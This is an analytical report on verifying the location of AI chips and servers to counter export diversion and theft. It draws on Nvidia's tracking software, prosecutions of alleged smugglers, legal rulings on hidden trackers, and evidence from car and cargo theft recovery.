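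Nvidia has weakened its own case that tracking is infeasible by requiring its foreign cloud customers to use software that Nvidia says verifies which GPUs they have and where. The software has enrolled 100,000 GPUs, which shows that it can collect inventories at scale. The industry is right, however, that it hasn't been tested against customers who try to cheat.

Testing the system wouldn't be difficult. Nvidia could give a hostile team 50 enrolled servers and let them try to evade tracking by any means, such as faking network addresses, altering the agents or moving chips to another country. It could then publish how many of the attempts the system detected. The bureau could require such a test before accepting any product under the new law.

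Cost seems to be a weaker objection. Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence for free, and the agent uses less than 1% of a server's processor. Even at the higher estimate of $12.5 million a year, a network of landmark servers covering 100,000 GPUs would cost $125 per GPU each year, or about 0.2% of the estimated price of a Rubin GPU. That share would fall as more chips joined.

Following up the alarms would probably cost more than running the network. On the earlier assumption that 2% of honestly held chips go silent for a month, 100,000 chips would include 2,000 silent ones. If they went silent in whole servers of eight, there would be 250 cases to investigate. At one working day per case, this would take about 12 full-time staff, and most of their work would be reading repair invoices. The expense would be trivial for a company of Nvidia's size but could be a heavy burden on a government office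 with few inspectors abroad.

The requirement would be harder to meet for data centres that keep their machines off the internet for security, because they can't send Nvidia a continuous stream of reports. The agent has an offline mode that saves the data to a file, but the file contains no timed response to a distant landmark. A law with no exemption for these sites would be unworkable for some legitimate users, but an easy exemption would attract smugglers. On-site inspection is probably the only good substitute.

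### Backdoors and new weaknesses

China's main internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could be backdoors giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies it, according to TRT World. The regulator has some grounds for concern even if nothing is hidden in the chips today. A Chinese company that buys an American GPU can't inspect all of its firmware. If American law requires the chip to send reports about itself, the buyer has to trust that they contain only what the law requires and that a later update won't add to them. American officials would have the same worries about Chinese chips in their own data centres.

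Fleet Intelligence partly addresses this. Customers can read the agent's source code, watch its network traffic and uninstall it. The agent has no command that would let Nvidia turn off a GPU. Security specialists cited by TRT World also think that location verification can be built without weakening the chip or revealing customers' data. However, the published code covers only the agent, not the GPU's firmware or the service that stores the reports, so a buyer who distrusts Nvidia can't settle the question by reading it.

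The dispute is also commercial, because suspicion of American hardware gives Chinese officials a reason to favour domestic chips, and a compulsory tracking law would strengthen that reason. When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, analysts doubted that the Chinese authorities would let companies buy them. A rumoured backdoor can therefore damage Nvidia nearly as much as a real one. This argument is somewhat weaker now, because Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country.

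A breach of Fleet Intelligence would be serious even if its agent contained no backdoor, because the service gathers the locations, network addresses and software versions of its customers' AI servers in one place. Since version 1.1 it has also checked each machine against Nvidia's database of known security flaws. An intruder could therefore learn where a company keeps its most valuable machines and which of them lack security updates.

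The risk grows with each customer that Nvidia or Congress forces to join. A tracking system could hold much less data. To find a diverted chip, an official needs its identity, its approximate location and the time it last responded, but not its temperature, workload or missing updates. Nvidia could offer location checks separately to customers who don't want the maintenance service.

A tracking mechanism built into the chip's hardware is hard for a smuggler to remove, but a flaw in it would also be hard to repair and would affect every chip of that model until the owners replaced them. Software is easier to repair but also easier to defeat. Putting signing keys inside the chip and replaceable software outside it seems a sensible compromise, and newer Nvidia chips already work roughly this way.

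### Inspections that everyone expects

Physical inspection is meant to catch what software misses, but it works poorly when the owner knows inspectors are coming. In the Super Micro case, the replica servers were allegedly there to satisfy inspectors. An owner with a week's warning can borrow machines, print labels and fill the empty racks. Critics of the current checks therefore want random, short-notice inspections.

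The usual objection to surprise visits is that they require permission from the host country and the building's owner, and that they disrupt work. Nvidia has an advantage over a government here because it can put inspection rights in its sales contracts and send staff from its local offices. But it may not want to offend a large customer, and an inspector who works for the seller has less reason to look hard.

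Even a careful count of hardware is evidence only for the day it is done. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for suspected diversion, by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the count was accurate, it is good evidence of where those GPUs were at the time, but it doesn't rule out that some left the following month.

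Inspection and tracking together would be much harder to cheat than either alone. If an inspector had the chips in 20 randomly chosen servers sign challenges on the spot, replicas would fail at once. Borrowed machines would sign correctly, but the sales records would show that they belonged to another customer. The daily reports would also show whether the machines had been running at that site before the inspector announced the visit, or had all come online the night before the inspection.

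## What criminal cases show about trackers and diverted servers

Investigators can hide a tracker in a shipment before it leaves, so they don't have to wait for the buyer to install tracking software. In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had been hiding trackers in shipments of AI servers. Prosecutions before and since show how people allegedly divert servers and what exposes them, though courts have so far convicted only a few of the defendants.

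### Trackers in the packaging

Two people with direct knowledge of the practice told Reuters that US authorities put trackers only in shipments they were already investigating and thought likely to end up in China. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, says the trackers help build cases against people and companies that profit from breaking export rules. US agencies have used the same method for decades on other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

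Five other people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro, usually hidden in the packaging. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the outside of the boxes, smaller ones inside the packaging and others inside the servers. Some of the large ones were about the size of a smartphone. The sources didn't know who had installed the trackers or where along the route. They said that the Bureau of Industry and Security usually takes part in such operations, and that Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI sometimes do.

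Reuters gave no reason for using several trackers in one shipment, but some are obvious. A smuggler who finds the large tracker may not look for others. A tracker on the box has a clearer signal and room for a bigger battery, but it is useless once someone throws the box away. One inside the server stays with the goods, but the steel case weakens its signal.

Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. Nvidia said it doesn't install secret tracking devices in its products, which doesn't rule out the authorities adding them later. Super Micro declined to discuss its security practices, and AMD didn't reply. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Uses Secret Trackers to Trace AI Chips Diverted to China* (2025).

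Smugglers already knew about the trackers. One of Reuters' sources had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Super Micro servers, and people involved in diversion said they check shipments for them. I-Connect007 quotes a Justice Department affidavit in which an alleged smuggler tells someone to look carefully for a tracker and adds, "Who knows what they will do?" The affidavit is probably from the ALX Solutions case, which prosecutors announced that month. The message is good evidence that smugglers worry about trackers, but it doesn't show that this shipment contained one.

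### What the law allows

American courts have ruled on hidden trackers since police used radio beepers. In United States v. Knotts (1983), officers had, with the seller's consent, put a beeper in a container of chloroform before a suspect bought it. The Supreme Court held that they didn't need a warrant to track the container along public roads. A year later, in United States v. Karo, the court allowed agents to put a beeper in a can of ether with the supplier's consent, but held that they needed a warrant to monitor it inside a private house. In United States v. Jones (2012), it ruled that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and using it to follow him was a search under the Constitution.

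Agents therefore have the strongest legal position if the seller agrees to the tracker before handing over the goods, or if they have a warrant. Under the federal rules of criminal procedure, a judge can authorise a tracker for up to 45 days and extend the period for good reason. Tracking a server through two months in a Malaysian warehouse would require an extension. The government must normally notify the person it tracked within 10 days of finishing, but a judge can delay the notice.

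Export officers also have wide powers to inspect goods leaving the country, which could let them install a tracker. The Justice Department's announcements of the cases below don't mention tracking warrants, so it isn't clear which legal basis agents have used to track AI servers. If nobody at Dell knew about the trackers in its shipment, agents didn't have Dell's consent, but a distributor or carrier may have consented instead.

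### Payments from the wrong place

The ALX case shows that investigators can learn a lot from ordinary records. In August 2025 agents arrested two Chinese nationals in California and accused them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China without licences between October 2022 and July 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, their company, ALX Solutions, sent at least 21 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. None of the supposed recipients paid for the goods. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including one payment of $1 million. Agents searched the company's office, seized the pair's phones and found messages about sending chips to China through Malaysia.

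ALX bought more than 200 H100 chips from Super Micro and declared that its customers were in Singapore and Japan, according to The Sun Malaysia. An earlier warning came when US export officers in Singapore tried to check a $28.5 million invoice from 2023. They couldn't confirm that the goods had arrived, and the customer named on the invoice wasn't at its listed address. Visiting an address costs very little compared with a shipment of that value.

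The ALX case has probably led to at least one conviction, since the details of two news reports fit it. *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reported in January that a Chinese national in Southern California had admitted conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars". *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reported that a California federal court sentenced a Chinese national in June to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy. The ALX pair were arrested on a charge that carries up to 20 years.

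Payments also play a large part in the most recent American case. On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer, over servers worth more than $300 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the charges, which prosecutors have not yet proved. They allege that Earthmade bought restricted servers in 2023 and 2024, gave the manufacturers false documents about who would use them, and sent the servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Khaleej Times' *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of $300 million* (2026) gives the maximum sentence as 50 years.

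Two shipping companies based in Malaysia paid Earthmade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Shipping companies normally move goods rather than buy them, so payments this large should have led a bank or supplier to ask what they were for. One of Lui's alleged orders was for 27 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. At that price, the alleged $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers.

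Two months after Lui ordered the 27 servers, an alleged accomplice emailed a Malaysian government official that the servers had gone on to a Chinese buyer, according to RedState's *America Builds It, China Gets It* (2026). If so, the official had a written account of the diversion about two and a half years before the arrest. The Justice Department hasn't said when American investigators learned of the email.

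### Sellers who asked questions

A seller can stop a diversion before any hardware moves. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with trying to buy servers for China in the name of companies in Thailand. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, one of them ordered 750 servers from a California company in October 2023 for about $170 million, signed a certificate that the servers weren't going to China, and paid more than $20 million in advance. Of those servers, 600 contained restricted chips.

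The order failed after the buyer asked the seller to copy two associates on an email. The seller noticed that one had a company based in China and that nobody from the Thai firm was on the list. The chip manufacturer then tried to verify the Thai customer and couldn't. An order for another 500 servers, placed in the name of a second Thai company, also failed. The defendants' text messages later gave prosecutors evidence of intent. In one, a defendant told another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". All three defendants are presumed innocent unless a court convicts them.

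If the 750 servers each cost about the same, these two companies kept roughly $136 million of restricted servers out of the scheme. That is more than the authorities have announced seizing in any of the other cases here. Both companies had a reason to approve the order, since refusing it could lose them a very large sale.

Customer checks are much weaker if someone on the inside wants the sale to succeed. Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, alleged this kind of inside help in August 2026, when they charged eight people over 130 B300 servers that Super Micro had sold to a Taiwanese company. The servers would be worth about $72 million at the American price. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a Taiwanese news article on a November hearing, reports that staff from Super Micro and Nvidia inspected the buyer's rented machine room in September 2025. Prosecutors allege that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan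 branch knew the room couldn't support 130 such servers and hid this from Nvidia's inspectors.

The buyer allegedly resold the first two servers to customers in mainland China. When someone tried to export the last 56 through Japan, Taiwanese customs demanded a permit for strategic goods, and the false documents submitted to get one exposed the scheme. At the hearing, a project manager from the company that owned the machine room denied wrongdoing and compared his employer to a landlord.

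### Goods stopped on the way

The largest announced seizure came from the Operation Gatekeeper investigation. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the pleas that December in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork about the goods and their recipients. Hsu faced up to 10 years in prison, and the court scheduled his sentencing for February 2026.

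Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation, and those charges are separate from what Hsu admitted. One allegedly had workers at American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The other allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled goods and, after the authorities detained some equipment, helped prepare a false story to tell the authorities.

Hsu's deals also left a financial trail. The Wire China found in court documents that a company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 GPUs. The Lenovo order alone would have looked like an American company buying American technology.

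The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash, but the announcement doesn't give separate figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the hardware they recovered. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that Hsu and his company paid $53 million for chips, and that prosecutors think about $50 million worth reached China. If both figures are right, most of what the authorities seized must have been cash or have come from other people in the network.

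A Florida case gives a clearer count. In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with running exports through Malaysia and Thailand, using a front company that was registered as a property business but had never handled any property. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the group sent 400 A100 chips to China in two exports. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The government is seeking to confiscate the H200s. Prosecutors haven't said how agents knew about these two exports in time. A tracker in an earlier shipment could explain it, but so could an informant or a supplier who became suspicious.

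### Replica servers

The Super Micro case is the largest by value. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan named Steven Chang, and a broker named Willy Sun. They allege that the three had a company in South-East Asia order servers as if for its own use and then send them to China in unmarked boxes.

The $2.5 billion usually quoted for this case is what the South-East Asian company spent on servers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The full amount diverted may be much higher, but the announcement gives no total.

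The defendants allegedly set out thousands of the replica servers described earlier. Super Micro's own auditors inspected them in August 2025, about three months after the last of the $510 million in servers had gone. According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, some of the same replicas were in a warehouse for a US Commerce Department inspection that December, and Sun made false statements to the inspecting officer. Warehouse cameras recorded people moving labels onto the replicas. Nobody has said publicly whether the replicas passed either inspection.

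Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice. The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and his sentencing is due in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, so prosecutors still have to prove his guilt. The court had set his trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

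### How the cases came to light

Prosecutors often describe their evidence without saying what first made them suspicious. The table therefore separates the known triggers from evidence that investigators may have collected later.

| Case | What exposed it | Other evidence described | Hardware stopped or seized | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Probably documents and a failed address check | Payments; messages on seized phones | None announced | Probably one guilty plea and a prison sentence |
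| Florida | Not disclosed | Payments; false contracts | 50 H200s and ten supercomputers | Four people charged |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Not disclosed | Payments; false shipping papers | Part of a $50 million seizure that included cash | One man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Orders through Thailand | Customer checks by the seller and chip manufacturer | Text messages | None left the seller | Three people charged |
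| Super Micro | Not disclosed | Camera footage; encrypted messages | None announced | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one fugitive |
| Taiwan | False documents in a permit application | Inspection of the machine room | Apparently the last 56 servers | Eight people charged |
| Earthmade | Not disclosed | Payments; an email to an official | None announced | One man charged |

Prosecutors haven't publicly credited a tracker with recovering hardware in any of the seven cases, or mentioned an informant. This silence is only weak evidence that trackers don't work, because prosecutors have good reason to keep a covert method secret, and a guilty plea avoids the trial at which it might have been revealed. But the Justice Department did publish stills from the warehouse cameras. If trackers had regularly led agents to missing servers, it would probably have publicized at least one example to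 deter smugglers.

A tracker also can't prove the whole offence. To get a criminal conviction under the export law, prosecutors have to show that the defendant broke it wilfully. A tracker's position in Shenzhen doesn't show what the exporter knew, but messages and payments do. This may be another reason why the published evidence comes largely from phones and bank records.

Trackers would be most useful for alerting officials sooner. Lui's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, but agents did not arrest him until October 2026. The Super Micro defendants allegedly sent half a billion dollars' worth of servers to China in a few weeks, about 10 months before prosecutors announced charges. If a tracker reported from the wrong country within days, officials could hold the next shipment even if they could not recover the first. When authorities did stop hardware, they seem to have done so before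 it reached China, and none of the announcements describes a server being recovered from there.

In the Super Micro case, the servers were allegedly moved to new boxes before their last journey, which would have defeated many trackers. A tracker left in the old packaging would still have shown where the servers were repackaged, and that might have been enough to prompt a visit.

Smugglers who make many shipments are also much easier to catch than those who make one. If agents put trackers in one in 20 shipments and smugglers find half of them, each shipment has a 2.5% chance of carrying a tracker that nobody finds. Over 21 shipments, as in the ALX case, the chance of at least one such tracker is 41%. Both rates are invented, and agents choose suspicious shipments instead of picking at random, so the real chance for an obvious target may be higher. Searching every server for a tracker that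 is usually absent also takes time.

### How much goes undetected

These cases aren't a fair sample of smuggling. Each of the six American cases involves at least one person who lived or did business in the United States, where agents could search an office or obtain bank records. A reseller who bought servers in Singapore and sold them to a broker in Hong Kong would be much harder to charge, and people like the Shenzhen traders described earlier hardly appear in the American cases.

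Few estimates of the total exist. PC Gamer's *Alleged 3-person smuggling operation* repeats a claim that smugglers sent $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls in 2025, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The Super Micro charges make it more believable, since that one alleged scheme sent about half as much in a few weeks of the same spring. If the $1 billion includes those shipments, all other smugglers combined would have needed to send only another $490 million.

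The number of chips that $1 billion represents depends on the price. Hsu's order from Lenovo works out at about $23,000 per GPU, so $1 billion would buy about 43,000. At the price of Lui's servers, assuming eight GPUs in each, it would buy about 28,000. If the $1 billion was what Chinese buyers paid, the number would be lower, because they pay more than American buyers.

Prosecutors say about $860 million worth of hardware reached China in the Super Micro, Earthmade and Gatekeeper cases combined. That total suggests a minimum for the amount smuggled, though nearly all of it is still an allegation. If smuggling had run at $1 billion a quarter for two years, these three cases would account for about 11% of it. Nobody has shown that it did, and the quarterly figure comes from one busy quarter after a rule change, which is a poor basis for a two-year total.

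The sharp rise in Chinese asking prices for B300 servers during 2026 is a more current but rough sign. Enforcement may have made smuggled servers scarcer, but the new limits on renting chips abroad probably also increased demand for them, and the asking prices don't show how much each contributed.

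## From a signal to a recovered machine: evidence from vehicles and cargo

To recover a server after a tracker reports it in the wrong place, someone with the right to take it must reach it before it is moved again. Very few accounts of recovered AI servers are public, so most of the evidence comes from cars and freight.

### The steps to a recovery

To recover a stolen server, the owner must first notice the loss. The tracker must then send a signal, and the position it reports must be true and precise enough to lead police to one building. The police need legal authority to enter, and they must arrive before the server is moved. Once inside, they must identify the server as the missing one and secure it as evidence, with a record of who handled it. If they don't secure it properly, the thief may go free even if the owner gets the machine back.

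The chance of a full recovery is the product of the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The probabilities below are assumptions for a server stolen inside the United States with a tracker hidden in its crate.

| Step | Assumed chance of success | Chance of recovery if this step never failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss within a day | 50% | 27% |
| Receive a signal that is true | 70% | 19% |
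| Narrow the search to one building | 80% | 17% |
| Obtain legal authority | 90% | 15% |
| Arrive before the goods move | 60% | 23% |
| Identify the server | 95% | 14% |
| Secure it as evidence | 95% | 14% |

Multiplying the values in the middle column gives 14%. Noticing every theft within a day would double that, while perfect identification would add less than one percentage point.

Noticing a theft probably matters even more than the table suggests, because the rest of the response can't begin until someone does. On 29 August 2026 a truck in Oakland collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware bound for Fort Worth, Texas, and disappeared. The theft report is dated 13 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026). Police traced the truck as far as San Bernardino County in Southern California and lost it there. The truck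 had been passed off as belonging to a food transport company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California*, so the collection may have looked normal.

Suppose that half of all stolen loads leave their first hiding place within two days, and that half of those remaining leave every two days after that. Two hours after a theft, 97% of loads would still be there. After 15 days, only about one in 180 would be, and even a perfect tracker would mostly lead police to places the goods had left.

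### How radioactive sources are watched

The United States has stricter rules for dangerous radioactive sources, such as those in some cancer-treatment machines and in gamma-ray cameras used to inspect welds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs the National Source Tracking System, a register of the most dangerous ones. Whenever a licence holder makes, transfers, receives or disposes of a source, it must report the source's serial number by the end of the next business day. It must also check its stock against the register every year. The register depends on these reports, so a dishonest holder could falsify its entries, much as an owner could falsify an inventory of AI chips.

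The commission's shipping rules help people notice when a shipment is missing. The sender and receiver agree on a latest arrival time, and someone must start an investigation if the shipment hasn't arrived by then. For the second most dangerous category of material, this time can be no more than six hours after the expected arrival. Shippers of the most dangerous category must also arrange for a control centre to monitor road vehicles continuously. If a six-hour deadline had applied to the Nvidia pallets, and the drive to Texas took about three days, someone would have raised the alarm around 1 September instead of 13 September. A server buyer could adopt the same rule at very little cost.

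### Hidden transmitters in cars

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards that is hidden in a car. It has its own power source and stays silent until someone activates it remotely. LoJack (2012), the company that sells it, describes the theft of a Jeep in San Diego in December 2011. Police entered the theft in their computers, which automatically activated the transmitter, and receivers in police cars soon picked up its signal. The company says the search uncovered a theft ring in Mexico.

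Police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of research by the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt. The average loss was about $1,000 with the device and $4,000 without it. The recovery rates cover thefts that somebody had already reported. For the remaining six steps to all succeed 95% of the time, each has to succeed about 99% of the time. Lojack achieves this partly because its signal goes straight to police, who already have the power to stop a stolen car and can identify it by its registration.

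The company's own later figures are similar. Digital Dealer's *LoJack Releases Third Annual Vehicle Theft Recovery Report* (2012) gives a recovery rate of more than 90% for 2011, against 56% nationally. But LoJack has an interest in reporting a high number, and none of these comparisons is an experiment, so people who buy a tracker may own different cars from people who don't, and park them in different places. More than half of stolen cars are recovered without a tracker partly because many thieves abandon them after a short ride, and server thieves have no similar reason to abandon what they take.

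Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, asked whether Lojack also prevented thefts of cars without it. They used data from 1981 to 1994 on 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study. Lojack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Because it reached cities at different times, they could compare changes in theft between cities that had it and cities that didn't yet, while adjusting for differences in the local economy, policing and the age of the population.

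They found that every three transmitters in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, which makes it less likely that a general fall in crime explains the result. After Lojack was introduced, car theft rates fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These declines are weaker evidence than the comparison across cities, because crime was changing quickly everywhere in those years.

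Hidden transmitters deter theft even of cars without them, because thieves can't tell which cars have one. A visible lock, by contrast, may just send a thief to the next car. The risk is highest for chop shops, which dismantle stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95% chance. One signal can lead police to everything in the building. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack led to the breakup of 53 chop shops.

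Ayres and Levitt estimated that a car owner who buys a transmitter gets less than 10% of the benefit, and that other car owners get most of the rest. They therefore concluded that people buy too few transmitters.

There are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Lojack needed agreements with local police before it could enter a market, so its arrival may have coincided with other efforts against car theft. Five years after it entered, only about 2% of cars there had it. A shop handling 50 stolen cars a year would still have a 64% chance of getting at least one with a transmitter, so a large effect on professionals is believable, but it is harder to see why someone who steals one car a year would stop.

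### When thieves know which cars have a tracker

Ford introduced Lojack openly in Mexico. From 2001 it installed the device free in certain new models, eventually in four states, and its dealers advertised the fact. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) compared insurers' records of thefts before and after. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or about 119 a year. In states without Lojack, thefts of the same models rose by 52%, or about 22 a year, so about 18% of the thefts avoided had moved elsewhere. Most of those seem to have moved to the nearest states, where the risk of theft for those models rose by 156%.

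Thefts of other models did not clearly rise. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this is because thieves were supplying a market for particular parts, and parts from another model wouldn't fit. Buyers of AI servers are probably similar, since someone who has ordered B300s won't want ordinary office computers.

The evidence is good on the direction of the effect, but it covers only insured cars over a few years. It also fits the American result. After the first year, owners had to pay to keep the service, and thieves couldn't tell from outside which owners had paid. Only 60% did, yet the reduction in thefts shrank only from 51% to 44%.

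If a server builder announced which models or routes had trackers, thieves might switch to the others. The builder would do better to hide trackers in a few per cent of its crates and announce only that some have them. Other shippers would benefit without sharing the cost, as car owners without trackers did, so an insurer or a government may have to pay part of it.

### Trackers on freight

No published study seems to compare tracked and untracked freight in this way. The available figures show how often cargo is recovered, but not which loads had trackers.

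Short and Murray (2025) obtained one large freight company's records for 2023 for *The Fight Against Cargo Theft*, a study for the American trucking industry. The company had 201 thefts and recovered all of the cargo in 72 cases and part of it in six. Fully recovered loads were worth about $93,000 on average, compared with about $233,000 for loads that were never recovered. Electronics had the lowest recovery rate among the commonly stolen goods. The company's percentages imply that it recovered at least part of the cargo in about 13 of 55 electronics thefts, or 24%, compared with 44% for everything else. These figures cover only one company in one year, but electronics are easy to resell and valuable for their size, and AI servers are an extreme case of both.

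The study's survey table also shows that 73.5% of the trucking companies that had cargo stolen recovered none of it, which the study misreports as the share of stolen cargo that is never recovered. Many of these companies had lost only part of a load, which is harder to trace and less worth pursuing, so the figure is a poor guide to whether a stolen truckload of servers would be recovered.

A tracker on one stolen load can lead police to another, much as one transmitter can expose a whole chop shop. In June 2026 a GPS tracker built into a stolen trailer kept transmitting from a truck yard near Chicago, although someone had changed the trailer's number plate. Police found about $300,000 worth of copper wire inside, according to Kundu in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*. The yard's owner then told them about another trailer that the suspects had left a week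 earlier, which held about $1 million worth of data-centre equipment stolen in Florida.

A tracker on the vehicle no longer shows where the goods are once thieves unload them. In July 2025, thieves in Reno, Nevada, stole a trailer holding about $15 million worth of Apple products and semiconductors. The trailer turned up empty in California several days later, according to FreightWaves' *Semi-trailer with $15M in Apple products, semiconductors stolen in Nevada* (2025).

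Thieves can also fake the signal. In another 2026 theft, a shipper was using an application to track server parts worth about $10 million from California to Texas. A car struck the escort vehicle, and the truck got away. Investigators found that someone had apparently falsified the truck's coordinates, according to IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* adds that the drivers in such thefts were probably accomplices. A tracker that the driver carries or knows about is therefore weak protection for this kind of cargo. A second tracker hidden among the goods would at least give the owner another set of coordinates to compare.

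Most figures on stolen AI hardware come from Overhaul, a company that sells shipment monitoring. It counted 111 such thefts in the United States since 2023 and more than $150 million in losses between June 2025 and June 2026, according to Blueconomy's *L'IA viaggia sui camion*. It attributes 92% of the thefts to deception rather than force. Overhaul is also promoting an insurance scheme that includes trackers on individual pallets, so it benefits if shippers are worried. Land Line's *Theft by deception continues to drive high-value losses* repeats Overhaul's statement that losses now regularly exceed $30 million and that such thefts occur weekly. Weekly thefts of that size would total more than $1.5 billion a year, about ten times the losses Overhaul counted.

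### Buildings, borders and spare parts

According to Gonzalez-Navarro, Lojack's signal can get out of a warehouse or a container, but only a nearby receiver can pick it up. That requires a network of antennas and equipped police cars, which nobody is likely to build around every industrial estate where a server might end up. A tracker that uses mobile networks works in far more places but is less precise. If it locates a server to within 300 metres, the search area covers 28 hectares, which could include dozens of warehouses, and a judge is unlikely to let police search them all. It would make sense to combine the two, using a mobile signal to find the district and a short-range radio beacon to find the building.

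Borders are a bigger obstacle to recovery. Scott Cornell of the Transported Asset Protection Association, an industry group, estimates that six or seven in 10 stolen shipments of all kinds end up overseas. Thieves often have a foreign buyer before they steal anything, according to Tom's Hardware. Freight investigators told WIRED that location signals from stolen components also suggest that many shipments leave the country, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California*. The owners in these cases didn't get their goods back even though the tracking worked.

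Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that American regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres abroad, so they need help from local police, who are more likely to give it for a theft than for a diversion. Theft is a crime everywhere, but a server that a company bought and then resold against American export rules may not count as stolen under local law, and police there may have no grounds to seize it.

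If the chance of obtaining legal authority in the earlier example falls from 90% to 10%, the chance of recovery falls from 14% to 1.5%. A perfect tracker, which always sent a true signal and identified the right building, would raise it only to 2.7%. Better trackers are therefore nearly a waste of money for hardware that has already reached an uncooperative country, except as a source of intelligence. They are worth much more while the server is still in the country of sale or a friendly port.

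Somebody who pays $1 million for a server can easily afford to have a technician search it for trackers, or to unpack it in a metal-lined room to block their signals. Few car thieves would go to that trouble for a used Honda, but smugglers already search AI servers for trackers.

Thieves can also split a server into parts. Land Line's *Don't be a turkey* (2026) cites a report from the freight security company CargoNet that thieves target separate processors, GPUs and memory chips as well as whole racks. If thieves sell a server's eight GPUs to eight buyers, a tracker fixed to the case will lead police only to the empty case. A tracker on each GPU board would help, but it would put eight batteries in a hot, crowded machine.

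Stolen parts can still be traced. After two pallets of RTX 5090 graphics cards disappeared from São Paulo's main international airport, one card appeared on a sales website with its serial number visible in the photographs. The number linked it to the missing shipment, but the whereabouts of the others remain unclear, according to Tom's Hardware. Owners should keep a list of serial numbers for the parts as well as the server. For GPUs that still run, a signed challenge or a fingerprint taken earlier would be stronger proof. Workshops that dismantle many stolen servers would also run the same risk as chop shops, because a single tracked server could expose the rest.

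### What recovery can't bring back

A new server in a crate contains little worth copying, but one stolen from a data centre may hold model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which can be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. LoJack says that police find 90% of its cars within 24 hours. That is excellent for cars, but a thief could copy the weights long before a server was recovered at that speed.

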